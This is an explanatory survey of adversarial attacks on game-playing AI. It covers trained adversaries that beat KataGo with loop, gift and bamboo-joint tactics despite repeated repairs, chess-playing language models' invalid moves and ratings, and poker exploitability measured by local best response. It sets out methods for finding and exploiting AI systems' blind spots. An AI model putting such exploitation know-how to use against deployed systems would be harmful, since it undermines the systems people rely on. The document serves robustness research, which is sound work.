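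The gift attack quickly becomes less effective as KataGo searches more. It works only if KataGo searches the area enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find the refutation, which is always only a few moves away. In a loop attack, the deciding mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. Pelrine reproduced the gift attack by hand against KataGo without search, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits.

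In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the retrained loop adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May network. It induced KataGo to form a larger, oblong loop and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because games against a deeply searching victim had come to require a lot of compute.

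### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method defends only against attacks that someone has already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to repeatedly find new attacks and train against them, a method called *iterated adversarial training*. They began with the unrepaired 2022 network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. Then they froze the victim and retrained the adversary to beat it.

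At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and also beat the adversaries of earlier rounds. The final program remained superhuman, though it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the network it came from. However, the victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the adversaries played very badly by ordinary standards. The victims also stayed vulnerable when they searched very little.

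The ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of games against the final program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries used loops, but the loops differed in size, position and especially the small group inside. A human would find each version about equally easy to stop by capturing the inner group before the adversary completes its capture of the loop.

The ninth adversary had developed alongside the victims, which might have given it an advantage, so the researchers trained a fresh adversary from the same early snapshot as the gift adversary, without access to the victims of rounds one to eight. It won 81% of games against the final program at 512 visits, using less than 5% of that program's compute. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page of the website, reports that the fresh adversary's win rate drops to 4% at 4,096 visits.

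This new adversary exploits the *bamboo joint*, a normally efficient shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. If the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays the other and the pairs stay connected. The adversary gets the victim to build a large loop that includes several of these joints, surrounds the loop, and threatens to cut one joint. The victim connects, which fills the loop's last liberty, and the adversary captures the loop on the next move. The victim could have saved the loop by capturing any of several adversary stones that had only one liberty left.

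The adversary did not win by searching more than the victim. It used 600 visits a move, but about half of these ran its own much smaller network, so its search took about as much compute as 300 of the victim's visits. When the researchers cut the search to 64 visits, three adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of their games: this one, the gift adversary and a third trained to beat a repaired program at 512 visits.

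### Replacing the convolutional network

The third repair tested Wu's suggestion that convolution causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer from scratch through self-play, and it cast doubt on his account. They estimated that its rating at 32,768 visits was just below the highest any human had reached. A version with 65,536 visits ranked ninth on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals.

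The original loop adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. A convolutional network trained in a similar way was also highly vulnerable to the retrained adversary, so the attack did not depend on anything specific to transformers.

The researchers also built a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black should win. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a deeper transformer might do better. But points on a small board are close together, so if the only problem were too few layers to connect distant points, the transformer should have done better on this position.

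Mixing the two designs looks more promising, though the evidence is limited. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They started from 24 openings that already contained a loop and played each 30 times against the original adversary. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the mixed network in 23.91%. However, they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. The transformer built by Tseng and colleagues had looked even better before anyone trained a new adversary against it.

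### What the next attack costs

Every repair would have passed a test that used only earlier attacks.

| Program | Win rate of an earlier attack | Win rate of a new attack | New attacker's total compute, as a share of the program's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits | 9% |
| After nine rounds | about 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits | 26% |
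| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The second column mostly shows whether the program has learned to handle one particular opponent. To judge a repair, an evaluator has to train a new adversary against the repaired program and record how much compute it needed to succeed. The last column gives this compute, counting all the training behind each adversary, including the earlier versions it started from. The transformer's figure is so high because the program had only 563 days of training on a single V100 graphics processor, about a quarter of what the original adversary had. The attack shows that the transformer is not human-robust, but because it took so much compute relative to its victim's training, it gives little evidence about the transformer's training-compute robustness.

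By this measure, the nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat when it searches deeply. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the original attack used 10% of KataGo's training compute, down from the earlier figure of 14% because they estimate that KataGo took more compute to train. The ninth adversary took 7,337 V100 days, more than three times as many as the original, but won only 59% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with the original's 97%. The fresh adversary that exploited bamboo joints stopped improving after 1,401 V100 days, and another fresh adversary won only 5% of games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' summary, also concludes that new attacks required more compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

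The nine rounds offered little protection when the program searched less. The fresh adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 V100 days of training, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the unrepaired program.

Wu's repair also raised the total training needed for an attack, from 2,223 days to 3,671 for the May 2024 network. But KataGo's training nearly doubled over the same period, so the attack needed slightly less training relative to KataGo's. Someone who already had Wang and colleagues' 2023 adversary needed only another 293 days of training, less than 1% of what KataGo had used.

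These training times are upper limits on what a successful attack needs, and one of them soon proved too high. Tseng and colleagues first retrained an adversary against the December 2023 network for 1,098 more days, and it won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The large-loop adversary started from the same point and trained for only 293 more days, against the May 2024 network, yet it won 35% of games against the December network at the same setting.

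A failed attack is even harder to interpret. The victims of rounds five, six and eight seemed to resist the adversaries trained against them, but the ninth adversary beat them all. The researchers think the earlier adversaries got stuck refining poor versions of the attack. The original adversary also made little progress for several hundred V100 days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. A team with a smaller budget might have given up before then and concluded that KataGo was safe.

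Training a program to defend against a known attack takes much less compute than finding the attack. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 V100 days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. This favours a defender who can retrain before meeting the next opponent, but not one whose program stays fixed after release. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while its adversaries are still learning. A defender who wants to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them also needs the compute to find the attacks.

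People can still carry out some of the attacks without a computer's help. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the first retrained loop attack. But he beat it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger loop, and he beat the transformer at 65,536 visits.

### Is self-play to blame?

Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, mainly because they think they have ruled out convolution. Practice against an equal leaves shared mistakes unpunished. It may also leave some kinds of position unexplored, which could lead the program to settle on a method of judging groups that fails badly on loops. They consider this explanation likely but allow that the fault may lie in deep learning more generally.

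One of the transformer's games against professionals supports them. Ryan Li beat it after playing the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening that KataGo had misplayed until Wu added examples of it to the training. The researchers had left those examples out of the transformer's training, and this different kind of network, also trained through self-play, had apparently developed a similar weakness. As the transformer grew stronger, it also became more vulnerable to the original loop adversary, so more self-play was not correcting that error.

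The comparison by Ju and colleagues complicates this explanation. They trained both of their 19-by-19 networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional network still lost most of its games to the loop adversary. Loops are rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples could cause the weakness whether the training games come from humans or self-play. This evidence is limited, because the network was small and a weak player might mishandle a difficult position for other reasons.

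Too little exploration also cannot explain why the repaired programs kept failing. By the ninth round, the victim had played thousands of games against loops, yet the adversary could still beat it with a slightly different inner group. In the AAAI 2025 version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues add that existing training methods do not generalise well from a limited number of attacks. Self-play may explain why KataGo never learned about loops on its own, but some other fault must have made it learn so narrowly from examples.

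A direct test of whether self-play is to blame would be to train a strong Go program by another method and then attack it. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that train against a whole population of strategies, or DeepNash, which approximates unexploitable play and has worked in the board game Stratego. They tried neither. If such a program judged loops correctly without hand-made examples, the case against self-play would be much stronger.

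### KataGo's newer networks

The latest network that Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024. KataGo had begun to release larger networks that month, but the team would have had to adapt its modified copy of the program to test them. KataGo's training website lists further strong networks from March and April 2026. According to *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, KataGo also released a transformer-based network around August 2026, which gave stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often.

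No published study appears to have trained an adversary against any of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks. The website's ratings don't measure how well these networks would resist one, because they still come only from games between KataGo networks. KataGo's developers use a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, and they caution that the ratings may be slightly inflated. The new networks may handle loops better, since they have had more training and some have a different design. However, the earlier transformer also looked safe against the original adversary until the researchers retrained the adversary.

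## Language models playing full games of chess

Chess is a good place to compare step scores with outcomes because engines far stronger than any human can grade every move, and each game has a definite result. Researchers have often looked only at the moves. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) lists 13 papers on chess-playing language models, and eight of them report no full games.

Language models play chess much worse than KataGo plays Go, and the main studies have tested them against random players, ordinary engines or other language models. Their losses may therefore not fit the pattern of good average play undone by a rare error.

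### How an engine scores a move

Most of these researchers use the Stockfish engine for grading. It looks ahead from a position and returns an evaluation in centipawns, which is positive if the player is ahead. A move's centipawn loss is the evaluation after the engine's best move minus the evaluation after the player's move.

A pawn matters more in a level position than in one where a player is already far ahead. Lichess, a free chess website, allows for this by converting the evaluation into a chance of winning. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, use its formula. For an evaluation of c centipawns, it is equivalent to

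win probability = 100% ÷ (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

A level position gives a win probability of 50%, an advantage of one pawn 59%, five pawns 86% and ten pawns 97.5%. Kolasani and colleagues use cutoffs from Lichess's code, calling a move an inaccuracy if it lowers the player's win probability by at least 10 percentage points, a mistake at 20 points and a blunder at 30. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) counts a loss of 5 points as an inaccuracy and 10 as a mistake, so mistake rates in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

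In each of the two invented games below, the model plays 40 moves. It plays the engine's top-ranked move 39 times and loses 500 centipawns on the remaining move. Both sides play soundly afterwards.

| Invented figures | Game A | Game B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-move rate | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Mean centipawn loss | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Evaluation before and after the bad move | +1000, +500 | 0, −500 |
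| Win probability before and after | 97.5%, 86.3% | 50%, 13.7% |
| Kolasani and colleagues' label | Inaccuracy | Blunder |
| Result | Win | Loss |

The step scores match because they cover only the model's moves and leave out the 1,000 centipawns that the opponent had already lost in game A. Win probability does separate the two bad moves, since one lowered it by 11 points and the other by 36. But the average loss over 40 moves is 0.3 points in one game and 0.9 in the other, and both averages look excellent.

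A best-move rate can also understate how well a model plays. Bhaskar and colleagues collected 1,000 positions in which at least five moves come within three percentage points of the best one. A model could miss the engine's first choice in most of these positions and still play almost as well.

People who grade moves face a similar problem, because most moves are sound. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh et al., 2026) tested language models as chess commentators on 265 moves, 224 of them sound. A commentator who never criticised a move would have been right 84.5% of the time and missed every mistake.

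### Losing to a player who moves at random

Kolasani and colleagues first had each model play 30 games as Black against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. On its turn, the model could view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It had no record of earlier moves. It lost if it failed three times to give a valid reply, or used ten exchanges without moving. A game that reached 100 moves by each side was a draw.

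The averages below cover the 44 models that scored anything at all. "Reasoning" models write out a long chain of working before they answer.

| How the game ended | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model checkmated the random player | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Random player checkmated the model | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Model failed to give a valid move | 24.4% | 71.9% |

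On average, all of the reasoning models' losses and 96% of the other models' losses came from invalid replies. Another 35 models scored zero, losing every game through invalid replies. In a wider set of 76 models, 62% of the invalid replies contained no action that the program could recognise, and the other 38% were attempts at an illegal move.

These failures were common. DeepSeek-R1 lost 60% of its games through invalid replies, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lost 90%. A further experiment suggests how much chess ability the invalid replies hid. Over a larger set of games, DeepSeek-R1 on its own completed 62.4% of its games and scored 32.3%, counting a draw as half a win. Kolasani and colleagues then passed its suggestions, and those of a weaker model, to a version of GPT-4.1 that gave the final reply. This group completed every game and scored 62.9%. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's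 score from 41.9% to 78.9%. The added models were poor chess players, so most of the gain probably came from finishing the games.

Blunders mattered little against the random player, because an opponent who moves at random seldom punishes them. GPT-4.1 mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves. OpenAI's o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at its low reasoning setting and 4.2% at medium. At medium, it found Stockfish's best move only 19.5% of the time, yet it lost none of its 159 games against the random player, winning 69% and drawing the rest.

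Showing o4-mini the earlier moves of the game cut its blunder rate at the low setting from 11.2% to 1.6%. Its score rose only from 73.3% to 76.7%, which is one extra point in 30 games and could easily be luck. The score may have changed so little because the model was losing points mostly through draws. In a longer run of 74 games at the low setting, it drew more than half, and about half of those draws came from the 100-move limit. That limit is not a rule of chess, and Stockfish's evaluation doesn't account for it. A model that is a queen ahead can therefore shuffle its pieces until the game is drawn without making a move that the engine would score as a mistake.

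The best models then played Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3, at its low setting, scored 71.9% against a level rated about 750 on Chess.com. It scored only 3.0% against a level rated about 1,375, which is ordinary weakness against a moderately strong engine. Its overall rating was 758, compared with 611 for the average Chess.com user.

The results against weaker levels are harder to explain. A player who scores 72% against a 750-rated opponent should score about 98% against one rated 250, but o3 scored 81.8%. Timeouts may account for some of the gap, since Kolasani and colleagues counted them as losses in these matches and they mainly affected OpenAI's reasoning models. However, Grok 3 Mini did not have that problem, and its scores also differed less between levels than the ratings predict. It scored 51.5% against the 250-rated level and 25% against the 750-rated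 one, where the formula predicts about 6%. The engine's lower levels may be closer in strength than their ratings indicate.

### When models fall behind

In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), language models play each other on Kaggle, Google's data-science platform. Eleven models played chess, and each pair played 40 games, with each model playing White in half of them. A model received the position and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. After an invalid reply, it was told only that the reply was invalid, and it could try again. A model that gave four invalid replies on the same turn lost the game.

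The ratings use a private scale that sets the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 1,325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 1,297, a gap well within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 had 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. The order is specific to chess, since Gemini 3 Pro lost money playing poker on the same platform.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate each model's win probability throughout its games. On average, the models had about the same win probability in the opening, but their chances diverged in the middle of the game, rising gradually for the strongest models and falling steadily for the weakest.

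A steady decline in an average over many games could come from many small errors in each game or from a single large one. If a model lost every game through one terrible move, made anywhere between move 15 and move 45, each game's graph would drop suddenly, but the average would decline smoothly. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at the individual games, which Kaggle has published.

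In games with many retries, invalid replies also came late, with only about 10–20% of the retries in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this is partly because models have memorised standard openings. One common error was to leave the king in check. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries a game and often more than ten, while the Gemini models averaged fewer than 0.2.

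The number of retries does not determine how many games a model forfeited. If ten retries were spread evenly over 40 turns, each attempt would have about a 20% chance of failing. The chance of four failures in a row would then be 0.16% per turn, and about 6% of games would end in a forfeit. But the failures cluster in difficult positions, so the true share could be much higher.

Models also needed more retries against stronger opponents, who create difficult positions that lead to illegal moves. So even a complete count of forfeits would not cleanly separate the effect of illegal moves from that of weak play, because some of the models that forfeited would have been losing anyway.

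When the models chose their own openings, they all favoured the Sicilian Defence. To check whether the rankings depended on it, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a second tournament in which games started from 20 popular openings, with one move already made by each side. The rankings barely changed, which is good evidence that they do not depend on one memorised opening. However, an opponent trying to exploit a model's weaknesses would probably choose unpopular openings, which this tournament did not test.

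### One correct move, or all of them

In many chess tests, the model gives a single move for each position. In a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, that move must match the answer exactly. The positions come from games in which a player, usually Stockfish at reduced strength, missed the only best move. The benchmark measures *accuracy per position*, the share of positions in which the model finds the right move.

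*Accuracy per puzzle* is stricter. A puzzle that requires checkmate in three moves contains three positions, and the model must solve them all. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, measured both on 300 checkmate puzzles with 600 positions in total.

| Player | Accuracy per position | Accuracy per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KinGPT-Chimera | 84.6% | 74.5% |
| Stockfish at its lowest skill level | 79.3% | 63.7% |
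| ChessGPT-Base | 27.9% | 16.1% |

A third of the puzzles had one position, a third had two and a third had three. If errors were independent, an accuracy of p per position would give an accuracy of (p + p² + p³) ÷ 3 per puzzle. This predicts 72% for KinGPT-Chimera and 64% for the weakened Stockfish, both close to the real figures. Independent errors can therefore explain the gap between the columns, without assuming that models become less accurate partway through a puzzle.

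High puzzle accuracy does not show that a model can play a full game. KinGPT-Chimera, a model with 25 million parameters, was trained almost entirely on puzzle positions. On 20 types of puzzle, it found the right first move 70.3% of the time, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B, a model about 160 times larger that was trained to explain its moves. Tang concludes that such scores mostly reflect pattern matching. When Bhaskar and colleagues had C1-4B play 32 full games against engines, it lost them all.

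The choice of training positions also matters. Tang trained another version of KinGPT only on positions from games between engines. On the checkmate puzzles, this version found the right move 2.2% of the time and a legal move only 28.3% of the time. It was trained on 55,000 positions instead of 13 million, so lack of data may explain much of the drop.

A model can also make legal moves without making good ones. RedPajama, a general language model with no special chess training, gave a legal move in 19.3% of positions. With up to ten attempts and a program that explained why each rejected move was wrong, it gave a legal move in 95.3% of positions but a correct move in only 21.2%.

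### Ratings in late 2026

Earlier results are a poor guide to how current models play. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 models could beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players and has a Lichess rating of about 1,600. A few did worse than a player choosing moves at random, mainly because they forfeited games by giving invalid replies.

By October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues had reported ratings of 1,822 to 2,201 for three general-purpose models on the Lichess scale. Their own model, QUEEN, reached 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's 2,730. QUEEN connects a small language model to a chess network and has learned to explain its moves in words. Each model played 32 games, four against each of eight fixed engines. Even under ideal conditions, a rating based on 32 games is uncertain by about 120 points either way.

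The same paper tests the models on 1,000 positions from human games. A move counts as a mistake if it lowers the player's win probability by 10 percentage points or more. In the first test, the model must choose a move that isn't a mistake. In the second, it must also predict how play will continue, and no move in the predicted line may be a mistake. The last column is a rough calculation from the results of the first test.

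| Model | Rating | First moves without a mistake | Whole lines without a mistake | Implied mistakes in 40 moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QUEEN | 2,697 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 11 |

QUEEN leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 8 percentage points on first moves, but its rating is nearly 500 points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 95% against Gemini. Gemini makes almost four times as many mistakes on first moves as QUEEN does.

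The gap between these two models is smaller on the stricter test, at under 4 points. To predict a full line, a model has to foresee all of the opponent's replies at once, whereas in a real game it sees each reply before choosing its next move. Requiring every move to be right therefore makes a test harder, but doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting who will win.

A public leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, includes newer models. The highest-rated language model is Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting, released in November 2026, with a rating of 2,243. It has played only 13 games, so the 95% interval runs from 2,038 to 2,449. Gemini 3.1 Pro is next, with 2,178 from 18 games. These ratings are not interchangeable with the ones Bhaskar and colleagues use for comparison with grandmasters, which are for blitz, a faster form of the game.

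### Rare failures or ordinary weakness?

Illegal moves no longer explain many losses among the best models. chessbenchllm allows one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. At the medium setting, 99.8% of Gemini 4 Carbon's moves were legal. If its games lasted about 40 moves, it made roughly one illegal move across all 13 games. At least four of its five losses, and probably all five, therefore came from weak play rather than illegal moves.

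The position tests suggest that most of this is ordinary weakness. A model that makes four or five mistakes in a game gives any competent engine several chances to take advantage, so the engine does not need to steer it towards a rare blind spot. QUEEN makes about one mistake a game, which is closer to the pattern of a good average with an occasional serious error. These counts are rough because they come from human games, and a model's own games may lead to easier or harder positions. They also treat a 10-point loss the same as a 60-point loss.

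A better test would take each lost game and find the move that most reduced the model's win probability. It would then check whether the model was level or ahead before that move, and whether its other moves would have been good enough to hold the position. If both are true, the model lost because of one blunder. The published studies instead report averages over moves, positions or games, so the share of losses caused by a single blunder is unknown.

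None of the opponents in these studies searched for a particular model's weaknesses. The random player ignores its opponent, the engines play the same way against everyone, and the language models tried to win each game. A rating of 2,243 is therefore a fair estimate of how well a model will do against similar engines. Like KataGo's rating, though, it is a poor guide to how the model would do against an opponent who had prepared for it.

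Someone preparing to play these models could start with two patterns. The models tend to play one opening, and the weaker ones make more illegal moves late in the game and when their king is in check. The main obstacle has been the cost of practice games. Bhaskar and colleagues often paid more than $15 a game for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at that price 10,000 games would cost over $150,000. Chessbenchllm lists Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting for $0.35 a game, which would bring the cost of 10,000 games down to about $3,500.

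## Poker: win rates compared with exploitability

Poker researchers have been trying for well over a decade to measure how much an opponent could gain by preparing for one particular program. The results often differ sharply from what the programs' competition records would suggest.

Most of this work uses Texas hold'em with two players ("heads-up") who may bet any number of their chips ("no-limit"). To start a hand, one player puts in a compulsory bet called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much, the small blind. Each gets two private cards. After a round of betting, three shared cards go face up on the table, then a fourth and a fifth, with another round of betting each time. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet) or raise. A player facing no bet can check (pass the turn without betting). If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins the pot.

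Researchers usually report results in big blinds won per 100 hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts the win rate of strong professionals at about 5. In a two-player game, a player who folds every hand loses the big blind half the time and the small blind the other half, or 75 big blinds per 100 hands.

### Why poker players have to mix

The simplest form of poker is Kuhn poker, which has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The first player can check or bet one chip, and after a check the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet must call or fold.

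Suppose the first player always bets with the king and sometimes bluffs with the jack. A second player holding the queen can call a bet by paying one chip for a chance to win three. If the first player never bluffs, calling always loses a chip. If the first player bluffs with every jack, calling gains one chip on average. Bluffing with a third of jacks makes calling and folding equally good, so the second player can't profit from either. By the same reasoning, the second player should call with a third of queens.

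A *mixed strategy* chooses between actions with set probabilities. Two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, perfect play means playing a Nash equilibrium strategy.

Mixing makes it hard to grade a single action. A first player who bluffs with every jack but otherwise plays perfectly loses 1/18 of a chip a hand against a perfect opponent, the same as a perfect first player would. Against an opponent who calls with every queen, this player loses 5/18 of a chip a hand. The player's error is bluffing too often, and it shows up in the results only when an opponent exploits it. No single bluff is a mistake, because a perfect player also sometimes bluffs with the jack.

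### Exact calculation in small games

Once one player's strategy is fixed, finding the best response is an ordinary decision problem, which a program can solve by working backwards from the ends of the game. At each of the adversary's decisions, the program uses the victim's strategy to calculate how likely each hidden card is, then picks the action with the best average result over those cards. It has to choose the same action whatever the hidden cards are, because the adversary can't see them. At the start of the game, the program has calculated exactly the most that any opponent can win on average against that strategy.

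Calculating exploitability exactly requires a complete strategy and a game small enough to search. According to Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)*, each player has six distinguishable situations in Kuhn poker and 468 in Leduc poker, which has six cards and two betting rounds. Calculating a best response in Leduc takes 30 microseconds, according to Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) in *Approximate Exploitability*. Limit hold'em, which fixes the bet sizes, has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and exact calculation is barely feasible. No-limit hold'em, as played in computer competitions, has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points.

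### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a fast substitute for no-limit hold'em called *local best response*. It is an adversary that can query the victim program for how it would play every possible hand. It starts by treating all the victim's possible hands as equally likely. After each of the victim's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the victim would have acted that way with it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

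It then looks only one action ahead. It assumes that the victim may fold immediately, and that otherwise both players will check or call until the end. Let P be the number of chips in the pot, c the cost of calling, w the adversary's chance of having the better hand at the end, and f the chance that the victim folds to a raise of a. Let w′ be the chance of winning against the hands that the victim would not fold. Then

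value of calling = w × P − (1 − w) × c

value of raising = f × P + (1 − f) × [w′ × (P + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)]

Folding has a value of zero, and the adversary takes the option with the highest value. For example, with 10 chips in the pot, nothing to call and a 40% chance of winning, checking is worth 4 chips. A bet of 10 that makes the victim fold 60% of the time is worth 5.6 chips, even if the adversary wins only 30% of the time when the victim calls.

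The adversary's average winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because no legal strategy can win more on average than a true best response. The adversary may win far less. Lisý and Bowling checked this against a player who always calls, whose exploitability they could calculate as about 5,000 big blinds per 100 hands. Local best response won 4,900 when it only checked and called in the first two rounds. It won 3,400 when it could bet from the start, because it went all-in as soon as it was a slight favourite instead of waiting for more cards. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) still uses local best response with betting delayed in this way.

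Lisý and Bowling then tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table converts their results to big blinds per 100 hands.

| Program | Adversary can only fold or call | Adversary can also bet the pot or go all-in | Highest bound found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperborean 2013 | 105 | 404 | 506 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 72 | 385 | 479 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 52 | 402 | 402 |
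| Act1 2016 | 41 | 260 | 330 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition, where fewer than 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands separated the top three programs in each match. Yet an adversary could win more than 300 from either of them, over four times what it could win from a player who folds every hand. Folding every hand is still a terrible strategy, because it loses 75 to almost anyone. Slumbot lost only 1.2 to the winner of the competition, and it loses far more only to an opponent who knows how it plays.

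Most of the losses came from grouping similar hands together. The full game was too large to solve, so the developers made the program play every hand in a group the same way, while the adversary distinguishes every hand. Solving the game for only a few bet sizes causes a separate problem. Lisý and Bowling demonstrated this with a program that distinguished every hand but was built by solving a game where players could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. An exact best response limited to those four options won just 9 big blinds per 100 hands against it, but local best response won 240 when it could choose among 56 bets in the last two rounds.

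A low bound is weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit. Against the same program, local best response with the four options lost 54, although the exact calculation proved that a better adversary would win. So the table can't establish that Act1 is less exploitable than Slumbot, which beat Act1 in the competition. The high bounds are more informative, but they assume an adversary that can look up the victim's probabilities for every hand, whereas a human opponent would have to infer them from play.

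### Training a best response

Local best response relies on a hand-written rule specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a neural network and tree search, trained by reinforcement learning against the fixed victim, much as Wang and colleagues later trained their Go adversary. When the search guesses the victim's hidden cards, it draws them from the exact probabilities implied by the victim's strategy. The adversary must still play without seeing the cards, so its winnings are again only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

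In Leduc poker, the neural-network version recovered 86% of a random player's exact exploitability and 93% of a trained agent's. In a simplified form of heads-up hold'em, it recovered 99% against a random player, compared with 65% for local best response. Local best response did better against a player who always calls, recovering 99% compared with 69% for the neural-network version, because it already assumes that the victim will call.

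The experiments also show that a head-to-head result can badly underestimate a weakness. When Timbers and colleagues had a near-perfect Leduc strategy play the trained agent, the strategy won 0.72 chips a hand, while the exact best response would have won about 2.4. The trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random.

Training an adversary can also fail. In chess, the method learned to beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style program, but not versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues think their adversary never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Similarly, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that trained adversaries won about 1.0 units a round against an early version of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, but only about 0.25 against later versions. Solly may have become less exploitable, or its weaknesses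 may have become harder to find.

Timbers and colleagues see the difficulty of finding an exploit as useful information. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. The amount of training an adversary needs to beat each program can distinguish them. Tseng and colleagues recorded the compute used for each of their attacks on KataGo for the same reason.

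### A poker tournament between language models

Game Arena, the Kaggle platform on which language models played chess, also ran a poker tournament. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) gives 4 February as the scheduled date for the final leaderboard. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that each pair of the ten models played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. Each player started every hand with 100 big blinds.

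To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers played every sequence of 100 hands twice, swapping the seats and cards the second time. Within a sequence, each model could read the history of all earlier hands, including both players' private cards, even when somebody had folded. Its instructions were to play close to equilibrium by default and to deviate only to exploit an opponent's habits.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
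| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 |
| o3 | +29.7 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 |

Grok 4 came third but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. It did best against GPT-5 mini, winning 90% of their matches. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that a few large wins produced its high average. As a hypothetical example, a model that won 100 big blinds per 100 hands in three pairings and lost about 9 in each of the other six would also average 27. A match also counts the same however many chips change hands, so Grok 4 may have lost most of its matches against some opponents and still won chips from them overall.

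A model's average therefore depends heavily on its opponents. GPT-5 mini's losses added about 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to the average result of the other nine models. Without GPT-5 mini, a model that had won mostly from weak opponents could drop several places. The effect varies by model, because GPT-5 mini had a winning record against both Gemini 3 models, which finished well above it.

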